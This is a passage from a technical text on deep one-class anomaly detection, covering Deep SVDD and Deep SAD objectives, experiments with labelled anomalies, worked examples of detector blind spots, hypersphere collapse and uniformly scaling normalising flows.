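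Huang and colleagues also object that the formula's two goals conflict. If the entropy of the outputs is at its minimum, the network maps every input to the same vector, so the output carries no information about the input. They argue that this is why Deep SAD trains in two stages. Pre-training is meant to preserve information and the later stage to make the outputs compact, so neither stage involves balancing the two goals. The weight β therefore never appears in the training objective.

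The conflict is easiest to see when the outputs have finite precision, as they do on a computer. A trained network always gives the same output for the same input, so I(X;Z) then equals the entropy H(Z). When nearly all the data are normal, H(Z) is close to H(Z⁺) unless the anomalies' entropy is extremely large. The formula therefore rewards and penalises almost the same quantity, and β determines which effect is stronger. This supports the objection to the formula. It is less certain that the conflict explains the two-stage design, because Deep SVDD already used autoencoder pre-training before anyone had proposed the entropy interpretation.

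Huang and colleagues start instead from the KL divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, and aim to make it large between normal and anomalous data. After dropping terms that they argue are non-negative, they arrive at

maximise [I(X⁺;Z⁺) − I(X⁻;Z⁻)] − [H(Z⁺) − H(Z⁻)],

where X⁺ and X⁻ are normal and anomalous inputs. This does not remove the problem. For a single deterministic network with finite precision, each mutual information equals the corresponding entropy, so the two brackets cancel and every network is equally good.

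Their practical solution uses two encoders. The first encodes the image, a decoder reconstructs it, and the second encodes the reconstruction. The reconstruction loss trains the network to keep information about normal images, a distance loss like Deep SAD's makes the second encoder's outputs compact, and a third term keeps the two encodings similar. All parts train together. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing images, this method scored between 4.1 and 4.9 points higher than Deep SAD with the same type of small network. However, the method also adds the reconstruction error to the anomaly score, so the comparison does not show how much joint training contributed.

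### Increasing the number of labels

The main experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They followed the one-against-nine design of the Deep SVDD experiments, with all training images of the normal class as unlabelled data. The labelled anomalies came from one of the other nine classes, while the test set contained all nine, so eight kinds of anomaly were new to the detector. Ten normal classes and nine choices of labelled class gave 90 runs for each amount of labelled data.

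The "labelled share" is the percentage of the whole training set made up of labelled anomalies. On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 normal images, a labelled share of 1% is about 50 anomalies and 20% is 1,250.

Deep SAD had two main competitors. An ordinary neural classifier learned to separate the labelled anomalies from the unlabelled images, which it treated as normal. A hybrid method first trained an autoencoder and then applied SSAD, a kernel method related to SVDD that can also use labelled anomalies, to the encoder's outputs. The average AUCs were:

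| Labelled share | Deep SAD, CIFAR-10 | Hybrid, CIFAR-10 | Classifier, CIFAR-10 | Deep SAD, MNIST | Hybrid, MNIST | Classifier, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.9% | 63.8% | – | 92.8% | 96.3% | – |
| 1% | 72.6% | 70.5% | 55.6% | 96.4% | 96.8% | 92.8% |
| 5% | 77.9% | 73.3% | 63.5% | 96.7% | 97.4% | 94.5% |
| 10% | 79.8% | 74.0% | 67.7% | 96.9% | 97.6% | 95.0% |
| 20% | 81.9% | 74.5% | 80.5% | 96.9% | 97.8% | 95.6% |

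On CIFAR-10, the first 50 or so labels raised Deep SAD's AUC by 11.7 points, and the next 1,200 raised it by another 9.3. Its AUC without labels was lower than the 64.8% reported in the 2018 experiments, which used longer training and differed in other settings.

These averages include the labelled class among the nine test classes, so part of the improvement comes from recognising a kind of anomaly that the network has already seen. All CIFAR-10 test classes are equally large, so the AUC is the plain average of nine AUCs, one for each anomalous class. Raising the labelled class from 60.9% to 100% would therefore add only 4.3 points. The eight new classes must average at least 69.2% with 1% labels and at least 79.6% with 20% labels, so labels from one class did help to detect others.

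The same arithmetic plausibly explains the classifier's low score with 1% labels. A detector that recognised the labelled class perfectly and guessed on the other eight would score (100 + 8 × 50)/9 ≈ 55.6%, which is what the classifier scored. The compact normal region helped most when labels were few, and with 20% labels the classifier did nearly as well as Deep SAD.

On MNIST, the hybrid method did slightly better than Deep SAD at every share of labelled anomalies, by 0.4 to 0.9 points once there were labels. Its settings were chosen using a tenth of the test set, including the labels, which may explain the small difference. On Fashion-MNIST, Deep SAD improved only from 89.2% without labels to 91.0% at a 20% share. A kernel one-class SVM on raw pixels, with the same tuning advantage, reached 92.8% there without any labelled anomalies. The evidence for Deep SAD therefore comes mostly from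 CIFAR-10, where simple features work badly.

Daniel and colleagues ran a similar test on photographs of cats and dogs, with one animal as normal and the other as anomalous. The labelled anomalies were therefore of the same kind as those in the test. Deep SAD still rose only from 49.9% without labels to 54.1% with 1% and 67.2% with 20%. An earlier method that trains a network to recognise how an image has been rotated or shifted scored 88.8% without labels. Labels cannot easily make up for features that do not capture the difference between the classes.

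### Increasing the number of known kinds

A separate experiment kept the labelled share at 5% and drew the labelled anomalies from one, two, three or five classes. Hidden anomalies made up 10% of the unlabelled data, so the figures are lower than in the table above. On CIFAR-10, Deep SAD rose from 71.8% with one known class to 75.2% with two, 77.5% with three and 80.4% with five, while the classifier stayed between 60.6% and 62.7%. On MNIST, the classifier improved much more, from 83.6% to 96.9%, close to Deep SAD's 97.3%.

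The averages do not show whether more varied labels make Deep SAD better at detecting new kinds of anomaly, because each additional known class leaves one fewer new class in the test. If Deep SAD always scored 89% on known classes and 69.7% on new ones, its overall average would still rise from 71.8% with one known class to 80.4% with five, as it did in the experiment. Settling the question would require separate results for known and new classes.

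In other experiments, Ruff and colleagues trained detectors on CIFAR-10 with outliers from outside the test classes. These were random photographs from a huge web collection, with CIFAR-10's own images removed. Deep SAD scored 94.5% with these outliers, compared with 81.9% when its labels came from a single class. But an ordinary classifier scored 96.1%, slightly more than either Deep SAD or hypersphere classification.

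Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) then varied the number of outlier photographs in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*. On CIFAR-10, hypersphere classification beat the classifier only when there were fewer than about eight outliers, and on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, fewer than about 32. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, hypersphere classification performed well with a single outlier, while the classifier needed many. The need for a compact normal region therefore seems to depend on the type of image as well as the number of labels.

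A few random photographs probably worked so much better than 50 images of one class partly because they were more varied. Variety is unlikely to be the whole reason, since Liznerski and colleagues also got fairly good results with outliers from one class. Their training differed in other ways too, such as randomly altering the images to add variety.

### When only some anomalies have labels

In the 2019 experiments that varied the labelled share, every anomaly in the training set had a label. But a company that has checked only a few of its records may have many more anomalies in its unlabelled data than it has found. Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, tested this situation by labelling between 1% and 100% of the anomalies and leaving the rest in the unlabelled data. For images, all methods took features from pretrained networks as input.

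They measured accuracy by AUCPR, the area under the curve of precision against recall, where precision is the share of flagged inputs that are anomalies. Unlike the AUC, AUCPR depends on how rare anomalies are, and random scores give a value close to the share of anomalies in the data.

With 1% of the anomalies labelled, Deep SAD had an AUCPR of 0.268 on the image datasets, below the median of 0.360 for methods without labels. It ranked last among the 16 methods that used labels. With 10% labelled, it reached 0.474 and ranked 12th, and with all anomalies labelled, it ranked first at 0.826.

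The objective could explain this pattern. When 1% of the anomalies have labels, there are 99 unlabelled anomalies for each labelled one, and Deep SAD pulls all 99 towards the centre. If the network cannot tell the labelled anomaly from the others, they all settle at a squared distance of about 0.1, as in the calculation above. Labelling more anomalies pushes more of them away from the centre and also leaves fewer to be wrongly pulled towards it, so the rise to first place cannot be attributed to the added pushes alone.

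*TripletAD* (2026) also compared methods with few anomalies, again using features from existing networks. With 46 training anomalies, or 1.3% of the CIFAR-10 training data, Deep SAD had an AUCPR of 0.254, while PReNet, another method for small numbers of labelled anomalies, reached 0.362. On AG News, a news dataset, Deep SAD was the best of seven methods, with an AUCPR of 0.527 from 87 anomalies. So although Deep SAD beat a classifier in the original experiments, it is not always the best choice when labels are scarce.

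## Why should an anomaly land far from the centre?

Training pulls normal data towards c, but a detector also needs anomalies to stay away from it. Ruff and colleagues argued in 2018 that the network "must extract the common factors of variation" to bring all the training outputs close to one point, and that anomalies therefore end up farther out. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) more cautiously describes shared features among the training samples as an assumption of Deep SVDD, and says that anomalies are expected to lie farther from c.

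The argument from compression to detection needs four premises:

1. To pull normal data together, the network keeps what they share and drops what varies.
2. Anomalies differ from normal data in something that normal data share.
3. The network does not send different inputs to the same place.
4. Distance from c ranks inputs by how abnormal they are.

The only distances in the Deep SVDD loss are those from the training points to the centre c. A function that matched a trained network on the training data but mapped every other input to c would have the same mean squared distance, yet it would give every new anomaly a score of zero.

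A real network has less freedom than this. Its architecture limits the functions it can compute, its weights start from an autoencoder, and weight decay discourages large weights. These restrictions influence where unseen inputs land, but the loss does not include those inputs' distances from the centre, so minimising it supports at most the claim about compression. The other three premises are assumptions about anomalies and the network's behaviour away from the training data. Deep SAD's labelled anomalies add constraints only at those points.

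### A counterexample in two dimensions

Suppose a detector monitors an electric motor. The first measurement, x₁, is the motor's temperature in degrees above or below its usual value. The second, x₂, is the supply voltage divided by the rated voltage. In normal operation the temperature varies with the load and the voltage is steady, so x₂ = 1. The training points are (−10, 1), (−5, 1), (5, 1) and (10, 1), and the network is a single linear unit without a bias term:

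φ(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

Let the weights start at (0.5, 1). The average output is then 1, so c = 1. Over the training data, x₁ averages 0 and its square averages 62.5, so the mean squared distance from c is

62.5w₁² + (w₂ − 1)².

This is about 15.6 at the start and reaches zero only at the weights (0, 1). The trained network's output depends on voltage but not temperature.

| Input | Score before training | Score after training |
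|---|---|---|
| (5, 1), normal | 6.25 | 0 |
| (10, 1), normal | 25 | 0 |
| (0, 3), three times the rated voltage | 4 | 4 |
| (50, 1), 50 degrees too hot | 625 | 0 |

Before training, the overheated motor scores far higher than any normal motor, and the motor with the voltage fault scores lower than every normal motor. After training, the detector catches the voltage fault but misses the overheating. The loss is as low as it can be, and the network has not collapsed, since its output still depends on the voltage. But the detector cannot pick up deviations in the direction in which normal data vary most.

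Gradient descent would in fact only approach w₁ = 0. With w₂ = 1, the overheated motor would keep scoring 40 times the normal average (2,500/62.5) while both scores shrank towards zero, so a suitable threshold could still catch it. A little variation in the voltage removes this escape. If x₂ has variance 0.01 around 1, unrelated to temperature, the loss becomes

62.5w₁² + 0.01w₂² + (w₂ − 1)²,

which is smallest at w₁ = 0 and w₂ ≈ 0.99. A motor at its usual temperature and 1.1 times the rated voltage, which is well within the normal range, then scores 81 times as high as the one that is 50 degrees too hot.

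Ignoring a direction can also be right. If x₁ were the brightness of a photograph, a user might want the detector to ignore it. The training data contain only values of x₁ between −10 and 10, so they can't establish whether a value of 50 should count as an anomaly.

*Detection of cybersecurity attacks through analysis of web browsing activities* (2021) found a milder form of this blindness in a simulation. Its detector used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance, and so on. The training data were 10,000 points from a 30-dimensional Gaussian, and the test anomalies were 100 points shifted away from the normal data by one to three standard deviations. The detector caught fewer anomalies when the shift was along the three directions of greatest variance than when it was along directions of small variance.

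### Does compression keep what normal data share?

For a linear network with one output, the loss shows exactly what training keeps. Suppose the measurements are uncorrelated, and the j-th has mean μⱼ and variance σⱼ². The mean squared distance is

Σⱼ wⱼ²σⱼ² + (Σⱼ wⱼμⱼ − c)².

Setting its derivatives to zero gives weights proportional to μⱼ/σⱼ². A measurement that varies a lot therefore gets little weight, as the argument requires.

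It is less certain that the network keeps what normal data share. Suppose the motor also has a smoke sensor, x₃, which reads 0 in all the training data because normal motors don't smoke. Then w₃x₃ is 0 whatever the value of w₃, so this weight has no effect on the training distances, and weight decay pulls it towards zero. A smoking motor with normal temperature and voltage would then score close to zero. Autoencoder pre-training may not help, because the autoencoder can reconstruct a constant zero without any information from the sensor.

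A low loss also doesn't require the network to keep every shared property. One steady measurement is enough to produce a steady output.

Reiss and colleagues tracked anomalies' distance from the centre during training, using a pretrained network and one class of CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. All outputs moved towards the centre, including those of anomalies. The ratio of the anomalies' distance to the average distance of the training data first rose and then fell, and the AUC rose and fell with it. Compression therefore separated anomalies from the training data at first, but further compression undid the separation. They also point out that a network can lose features that distinguish anomalies long before it maps every input to one point.

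They also report that Deep SVDD's training improved its starting features no more than whitening did. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes features uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. Like Deep SVDD, it reduces the influence of directions that vary a lot, but it doesn't remove them. In the motor example, the overheated motor would still lie more than six standard deviations from the mean after whitening.

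### Do anomalies differ in what normal data share?

Some anomalies differ from normal data only in their context. The review by Ruff and colleagues gives the example of a mean daily temperature below freezing, which is normal in the Antarctic but anomalous in the Amazon rainforest. If the detector receives the temperature but not the location, no training method can separate the normal case from the anomalous one.

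There is good evidence that the premise often holds for defects in manufactured objects. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (Rippel, Mertens and Merhof, 2020) compared two anomaly scores on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of 15 kinds of industrial objects and materials, with defects such as scratches and dents. Both scores used features from a network already trained to classify ordinary photographs. One was the plain distance from the mean of the normal features. The other was the Mahalanobis distance, which divides the squared deviation along each principal component by the variance of normal data in that direction, adds up the results and takes the square root. A small deviation therefore raises the score a lot in a direction where normal data hardly vary.

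With features from one of the later layers, the plain distance had an average AUC of 82.9% and the Mahalanobis distance 96.7%. Rippel and colleagues then removed some of the principal components and summed the Mahalanobis distances from all layers. The AUC was 94.8% with every component, 89.6% without the low-variance components that together account for 1% of the variance, and 95.6% with only those components. Nearly all the information useful for detecting anomalies was therefore in directions where normal data barely vary.

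This supports the premise about anomalies but weakens the case for learning features from normal data alone. Rippel and colleagues argue that a network has difficulty learning feature combinations that hardly occur in its training data, and these combinations were the ones that identified defects. The smoke sensor is an extreme case of this problem. Rippel and colleagues' network could represent these combinations because it had learned from a large, varied collection of other images.

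*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found something similar in an image classifier. The first nine principal components of its features classified images with 94.1% accuracy, while the tenth to the 512th gave 20.5%. Yet unfamiliar inputs and deliberately altered ones varied more than ordinary inputs, even along components with little variance. Features that contribute almost nothing to the training task can therefore still help detect anomalies.

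However, low variance is not a dependable guide to which features matter. Gula and Bertoldo (2023), in *Gaussian Image Anomaly Detection with Greedy Eigencomponent Selection*, also used MVTec AD, but chose components one at a time, picking whichever gave the best AUC on the test images. In seven of the 15 categories, fewer than ten components gave a perfect or nearly perfect AUC. The most useful components included some with high variance and some with low variance, with no consistent pattern. Because the search used the test labels, these AUCs do not show how well a real detector would do. The result is compatible with that of Rippel and colleagues, since the low-variance components can together contain enough information without each being especially useful. Components chosen using one kind of defect often worked poorly for other kinds.

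Which direction is most sensitive also depends on the type of change. *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?* (2019) shows that for two variables, the direction of smaller variance is more sensitive if a mean shifts, a variance increases or the correlation changes. If a variance decreases, the direction of larger variance is more sensitive, unless the two variables are very strongly correlated. A variance might decrease because a sensor breaks and a motor's measured temperature stops varying with the load. Each reading is still normal on its own, so a detector that scores single readings will miss the fault.

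### Can different inputs land in the same place?

The premise that different inputs always get different outputs is false for the 2018 networks. The CIFAR-10 network maps 3,072 numbers to 128, and no continuous function can do this without giving some different inputs the same output. A linear map of this size has at least 2,944 independent directions in which an input can change without affecting the output. The argument therefore needs the weaker premise that the anomalies a user wants to find do not share an output with normal data.

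Research on uncertainty in neural networks calls this problem feature collapse: unfamiliar inputs get the same features as familiar ones. It can happen even if the network's output is not constant. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) gives a condition that would prevent it. For all inputs x and x′,

K_L · d(x, x′) ≤ d(φ(x), φ(x′)) ≤ K_U · d(x, x′),

where each d is a suitable measure of distance in its space, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The upper bound prevents small changes to the input from having very large effects. The lower bound guarantees that inputs which differ also have different outputs. Deep SVDD has no such lower bound, and its loss falls when distinct normal inputs move closer together.

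*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) tries to preserve sensitivity with a penalty that keeps the size of the network's gradient above some value. This helped in its experiments, but the paper acknowledges that the penalty has no effect in directions at right angles to the gradient. For example, the motor detector with weights (0, 1) has a gradient of length 1 everywhere, yet its output doesn't change with temperature.

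### Does distance rank inputs by abnormality?

Abu Zaid and colleagues prove that the Deep SVDD loss permits a complete reversal of the ranking. Let the normal data follow a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, with d > 2, and place c at the origin. Consider a function whose output has length 1/(α‖x‖) for some α > 0. Less likely inputs lie farther from the origin in input space, but this function places them closer to c. The mean squared distance is

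1/(α²(d − 2)),

which approaches zero as α grows. For d = 12 and α = 10, it is only 0.001, yet an input at distance 4 from the origin scores a quarter as much as one at distance 2.

The proof leaves out weight decay and applies to functions in general. A network with only bias-free layers and leaky ReLU activations, which multiply positive and negative numbers by different constants, cannot compute this function, because doubling its input doubles its output. The result therefore shows that a low loss does not guarantee the right order, but not how often training produces the wrong one. The motor example with slightly varying voltage shows that even a simple network can learn a partial reversal.

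### What a volume term would add

Maximum likelihood includes a volume term that Deep SVDD lacks, as we saw when deriving the one-class objective. Abu Zaid and colleagues establish an exact connection between the two for uniformly scaling normalising flows. A normalising flow is an invertible network that maps data to a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. It is uniformly scaling if it stretches or shrinks volume by the same factor everywhere.

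In such a flow, the volume factor |det J(x)| from the earlier derivation has the same value k(W) for every x. With the same Gaussian distribution for the d outputs, the average negative log-likelihood over the training data is therefore

−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² − log k(W) + (d/2) log π.

The first term on the right is the one-class Deep SVDD loss without weight decay, and the last is a constant. Maximum likelihood adds the term −log k(W), which grows without limit as the network shrinks volume towards zero.

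If the outputs have mean squared distance A from c, multiplying each output's distance from c by t changes the Deep SVDD term to t²A, which is smallest at t = 0. With the volume term, the loss is t²A − d log t plus a constant, which is smallest when t²A = d/2, so the outputs keep a fixed, nonzero spread around c.

The volume term also repairs the motor detector. Take a flow with outputs ax₁ and b(x₂ − 1), with a and b positive and c at the origin, and let the voltage have variance 0.01 as before. Since k = ab, the loss is

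62.5a² + 0.01b² − log a − log b

plus a constant, and its minimum is at a² = 0.008 and b² = 50. Normal motors then score 1 on average, the overheated one scores 20, and the one with three times the rated voltage scores 200. The score is half the squared Mahalanobis distance, so both faults stand out.

After training, the score of a uniformly scaling flow equals −log p(x) up to a constant, so an input that scores 3 points higher than another has about one twentieth of the other's estimated density (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Deep SVDD scores have no such interpretation, and the difference between two of them does not determine how much more probable one input is than the other.

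Even a correct density does not determine which points are anomalous, because density depends on the choice of units and coordinates. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) makes this point in general. For example, let a waiting time x have density e⁻ˣ. A wait of 0.01 has a higher density than a wait of 5 (0.99 against 0.007). On a logarithmic scale the density is x·e⁻ˣ, and the order reverses (0.010 against 0.034). A uniformly scaling flow multiplies all densities by the same factor, so it preserves their order, but that order still depends on the coordinates of the input.

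### Experiments with uniformly scaling flows

Abu Zaid and colleagues tested the ranking on artificial data with a known density. The normal data came from a mixture of two Gaussians, one with variance 1 in every direction and the other with variance 5 in half the directions and 0.5 in the rest. They trained Deep SVDD, an ordinary flow and a uniformly scaling flow in 2, 8, 32 and 128 dimensions, and compared each input's distance from the centre with its true likelihood.

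Only the uniformly scaling flow consistently placed less likely inputs farther from the centre in up to 128 dimensions. The ordinary flow no longer did so at 128. Deep SVDD's distances looked almost unrelated to likelihood in low dimensions, and in higher dimensions its outputs formed separate clusters. The test was hard for Deep SVDD because the data had two centres. The experimenters also chose the Deep SVDD network with the lowest validation loss, which favours networks that shrink their outputs the most. The ordinary flow's full likelihood estimates, which include the volume term, were about as good as those of the uniformly scaling flow.

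The other main experiments did not include Deep SVDD, but replaced the ordinary flow in three existing flow-based detectors, FastFlow, U-Flow and CFlow, with a uniformly scaling one. The ordinary flow splits its input into two parts, u and v, and replaces v with g(u)·v + f(u), where f and g are neural networks. The factor g(u) stretches volume by an amount that depends on the input. The uniformly scaling version uses v + f(u), which shifts v without stretching it, and adds linear layers, which stretch volume equally everywhere.

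The table gives the average image-level AUC on MVTec AD and on VisA, another collection of photographs of defects, with the standard deviation over three runs:

| Detector | MVTec AD, ordinary | MVTec AD, uniform | VisA, ordinary | VisA, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastFlow | 91.3 ± 1.5% | 91.0 ± 0.9% | 88.0 ± 1.7% | 87.7 ± 0.6% |
| U-Flow | 92.7 ± 4.6% | 94.5 ± 0.6% | 84.6 ± 6.7% | 85.6 ± 0.6% |
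| CFlow | 72.5 ± 12.8% | 90.8 ± 1.1% | 82.5 ± 8.3% | 88.4 ± 0.9% |

The clearest benefit of uniformly scaling flows is stability. Much of CFlow's gain came from categories in which the ordinary version had failed badly. On metal nuts, its AUC rose from 32.6 ± 42.6% to 99.3 ± 0.2%. Other categories got worse. With FastFlow, the AUC on cables fell from 91.8% to 71.0%. The experiments support uniformly scaling flows as a more reliable component, but they don't show how much accuracy Deep SVDD loses by lacking the volume term.

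An invertible network must also have as many outputs as inputs. In all three detectors, a pretrained network reduces the image to features, which the flow then models. If the pretrained network gives a defective part the same features as an intact one, the flow cannot separate them.

### The assumptions

For distance from c to work as an anomaly score, Deep SVDD and Deep SAD rely on the following:

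- **One centre:** normal data form a single group around c.
- **Equal spread:** a given distance from c is equally unusual in every direction.
- **Clean data:** the training data treated as normal contain few or no anomalies; *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* describes Deep SVDD's input as solely normal.
- **Representative labels:** in Deep SAD, pushing known anomalies away also helps with unknown ones.
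- **Unaltered inputs:** nobody has modified an anomaly to make it land near c.

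## When does the network map every input to the centre?

In hypersphere collapse, the network computes the constant function φ(x) = c. Every input, normal or anomalous, then scores zero, so the AUC is 50%. The training loss, apart from weight decay, is also zero, its minimum, so a reader cannot tell from a low loss whether a detector is good or useless.

A nearly constant network can still detect anomalies. Suppose φ(x) = c + εψ(x), where ψ is informative and ε is tiny. All the scores are then close to zero, but their order is the same for any ε > 0, so the AUC does not change. The order is lost only when the differences become too small for floating-point arithmetic to represent. The greater danger is that training removes useful information while it pulls the outputs towards c.

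### Three ways to get a constant map

Ruff and colleagues proved in 2018 that three design choices permit collapse. The proofs ignore weight decay.

The first cause is a badly chosen centre c. If every weight is zero, the network gives the same output c₀ for every input. If c = c₀, all training points then lie at distance zero from the centre, and no other weights can achieve a lower loss. If the network has no biases and uses ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, c₀ is the zero vector, so c must not be zero. c must also stay fixed during training, because otherwise training could move it to c₀.

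The second is a bias term. A layer with weights W, bias b and activation function σ turns its input z into σ(Wz + b). If W = 0, the layer outputs σ(b) for every input. The later layers can then map this constant to the centre c, even if c has been moved, provided they can output c.

Adding a bias to the motor detector from the previous section gives φ(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where x₁ is temperature and x₂ is voltage. In the version with perfectly steady voltage, x₂ = 1 in all the training data and c = 1. The choice w₁ = w₂ = 0 and b = 1 has zero loss, and the detector now misses the voltage fault as well as the overheating. But gradient descent would not find this solution quickly. The loss is

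62.5w₁² + (w₂ + b − 1)²,

and if training starts at w₂ = 1 and b = 0, the second term is already zero. Training then changes only w₁, and the detector stays sensitive to voltage. Weight decay does favour moving the 1 from w₂ to b, because it penalises weights but not biases. With λ = 10⁻⁶ and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, however, plain gradient descent would need billions of steps. A bias makes collapse possible without necessarily making it likely.

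The third is a bounded activation function, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which stays between 0 and 1. Suppose one of a unit's inputs lies between 0.5 and 2 for all the training data. With a weight of 20 on that input and zero on the others, the unit's output always lies between 0.99995 and 1, and the next layer can use this near-constant as a bias. This works for any finite training set in which some input to the unit always has the same sign, since a large enough weight brings the output as close to the bound as desired. ReLU's only bound is zero, and a constant zero contributes nothing to the next layer.

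The design rules are therefore to choose c before training, keep it away from c₀, leave out all bias terms, and use ReLU or leaky ReLU instead of sigmoid or tanh. These rules prevent exact collapse because, in a network made only of bias-free layers and ReLU or leaky ReLU activations, doubling the input doubles the output. If φ(x) = c, then φ(2x) = 2c, which differs from c unless c = 0, so the network cannot map every possible input to c. It may still map all the training data, and most realistic anomalies, very close to c.

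### How a bias can come back

An input feature that always has the same nonzero value works like a bias. In the motor example, the steady voltage made w₂x₂ constant over the training data, which is how the detector reached zero loss without a bias term.

A nearly constant feature is almost as good. If it has mean μ and variance σ², a single output that uses only this feature, with weight w, has the loss

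w²σ² + (wμ − c)²,

and its smallest value is c²σ²/(σ² + μ²). For μ = 1 and σ² = 0.01, this is about 1% of c², the loss with zero weights. The network can therefore remove 99% of the loss while ignoring every other feature.

A wide network can also approximate a constant by averaging features that vary. If a ReLU receives a standard Gaussian input, its output has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. The average of 128 independent outputs of this kind has the same mean but a variance of only 0.0027. An output based on this average could reduce the loss to about 1.6% of c². Units in a real network are correlated, so averaging them would help less.

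Batch normalisation can restore a bias more directly. It rescales each feature to mean 0 and variance 1 over a batch, giving x̂, and then usually computes y = γx̂ + β, as *Learning Inward Scaled Hypersphere Embedding* (2018) explains. Both parameters are trainable, and β acts as a bias. If γ = 0, the layer outputs β for every input. Without γ and β, batch normalisation works against collapse at its own layer, because it restores the variance to about 1 unless the features hardly vary. Later layers can still shrink that variation.

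Ruff and colleagues used batch normalisation in their experiments, which follows their rules only if the trainable shift is switched off. *Time-domain anomalies in solar and stellar flares* (2026), which used Deep SVDD to search for unusual light curves, removed the batch normalisation layers from its convolutional blocks.

### Losing some dimensions but not all

A network can lose most of its latent dimensions without becoming constant. The squared distance from the centre c is a sum over coordinates, so if one coordinate of c is zero, training can set the weights of that output to zero. The coordinate then adds nothing to the loss and carries no information. Many implementations prevent this by moving near-zero coordinates of c to a minimum absolute value.

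Coordinates with nonzero targets can lose information too. Let h(x) be a feature that stays close to 1 on normal data, and let the network output φ(x) = h(x)c. All outputs then lie on a single line, even if the output space has 128 dimensions, and the score is (h(x) − 1)²‖c‖². The detector can still find anomalies that change h, but no others.

Reiss and colleagues saw features deteriorate during training on CIFAR-100. They also found that the effect of training on accuracy depended on the dataset. Their pretrained network had an AUC of 92.5% on CIFAR-10 and 96.0% on photographs of cats and dogs without further training. After a fixed amount of training to pull features towards a centre, the AUC rose to 96.2% on CIFAR-10 but fell to 91.9% on cats and dogs.

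They tried two remedies. The first saves a copy of the network every five epochs. For each copy, it divides a new image's squared distance from c by the training average, and it uses the largest ratio as the score. This gave 95.7% on cats and dogs. The second, elastic weight consolidation, adds the penalty

(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ and θᵢ* are the old and new values of a weight and Fᵢ is the average squared gradient of the original task's loss with respect to it. The penalty mostly protects weights that mattered for the original task. With λ = 10⁴, it gave 97.3% on cats and dogs and 96.2% on CIFAR-10. Training all the layers still tended to cause collapse, so Reiss and colleagues recommend adapting only the later ones.

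It is hard to choose when to stop training early because there are usually no anomalies to test on. *CA2* (2023) instead gives each training input its own fixed centre. A constant output cannot match centres that differ, and with squared distances its average loss is at least the total variance of the centres.

### Random labels and a minimum variance

*Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (Chong, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) proposed two additions to the loss that were meant to let networks use biases and bounded activations without mapping every input to the centre.

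The first asks the network to predict random labels. A linear layer turns φ(xᵢ) into k numbers zᵢ₁, …, zᵢₖ, and each receives a label y of 0 or 1, drawn afresh at every training step. With σ now standing for the sigmoid, the added loss is

L_noise = −(1/nk) Σᵢ Σ_q [y log σ(z) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(z))],

where y and z are the label and output for input i and task q, and n is the batch size. Chong and colleagues reason that a classifier has to keep the two classes apart, so constantly changing labels should prevent collapse along many different directions. But labels that are independent of the inputs give the network nothing to learn. The expected loss is lowest, at log 2 ≈ 0.69, when σ(z) = ½ for every input, and a constant network with zero weights in the linear layer achieves this. The added loss therefore disturbs training without ruling out collapse.

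The second addition penalises low variance within a batch:

L_var = max{0, τ − v},

where v is the variance of the outputs in the batch, averaged over the latent dimensions. The threshold τ starts at 0.1 and falls by a factor of 10 every three epochs, so by epochs 28 to 30 it is 10⁻¹⁰ and hardly restricts the network. The average also permits partial collapse. With 100 dimensions, one with variance 10 and 99 with variance 0 give v = 0.1.

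The total loss is L_SVDD + aₜL_reg, where L_reg is one of the two additions. The weight aₜ adapts at each step t:

aₜ = αaₜ₋₁ + β(1 − α) L_SVDD/L_reg,

with a₀ = 0, α = 0.9 and β = 0.5. If the ratio of the losses is steady, aₜ settles at half that ratio, and the added term is half as large as the SVDD loss. This prevents either term from dominating, but it has an awkward consequence for random labels. L_noise stays near 0.69, so its weight falls towards zero along with the SVDD loss, and the protection is weakest when the network is closest to collapse.

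Chong and colleagues took ResNet-18, an 18-layer network already trained on other images, and trained it further for up to 30 epochs in batches of 50. Besides the usual one-against-nine test on CIFAR-10, they made anomalies by altering images from CIFAR-10, VOC2012 (photographs) and WikiArt (paintings). They either cut an image into a grid and shuffled the blocks or drew random coloured strokes on it. The table gives average AUCs over five runs for the one-class objective. The last column is for a competing method that learns to recognise geometric transformations of images.

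| Test | Standard | With biases | Biases and random labels | Biases and variance penalty | Transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one against nine | 67.9% | 67.7% | 68.6% | 67.6% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10, thin strokes | 85.7% | 85.1% | 91.3% | 86.0% | 73.7% |
| VOC2012, 2 × 2 blocks | 65.6% | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.3% | 78.8% |
| VOC2012, 8 × 8 blocks | 80.6% | 79.0% | 81.7% | 79.4% | 87.4% |
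| VOC2012, medium strokes | 73.6% | 72.9% | 76.6% | 78.7% | 66.7% |
| VOC2012, thick strokes | 70.2% | 76.5% | 78.8% | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| WikiArt, 2 × 2 blocks | 69.0% | 69.1% | 69.7% | 67.7% | 81.1% |
| WikiArt, 8 × 8 blocks | 78.9% | 79.0% | 79.7% | 80.7% | 88.3% |
| WikiArt, medium strokes | 81.8% | 81.4% | 81.8% | 75.7% | 64.0% |
| WikiArt, thick strokes | 84.0% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 78.5% | 69.2% |

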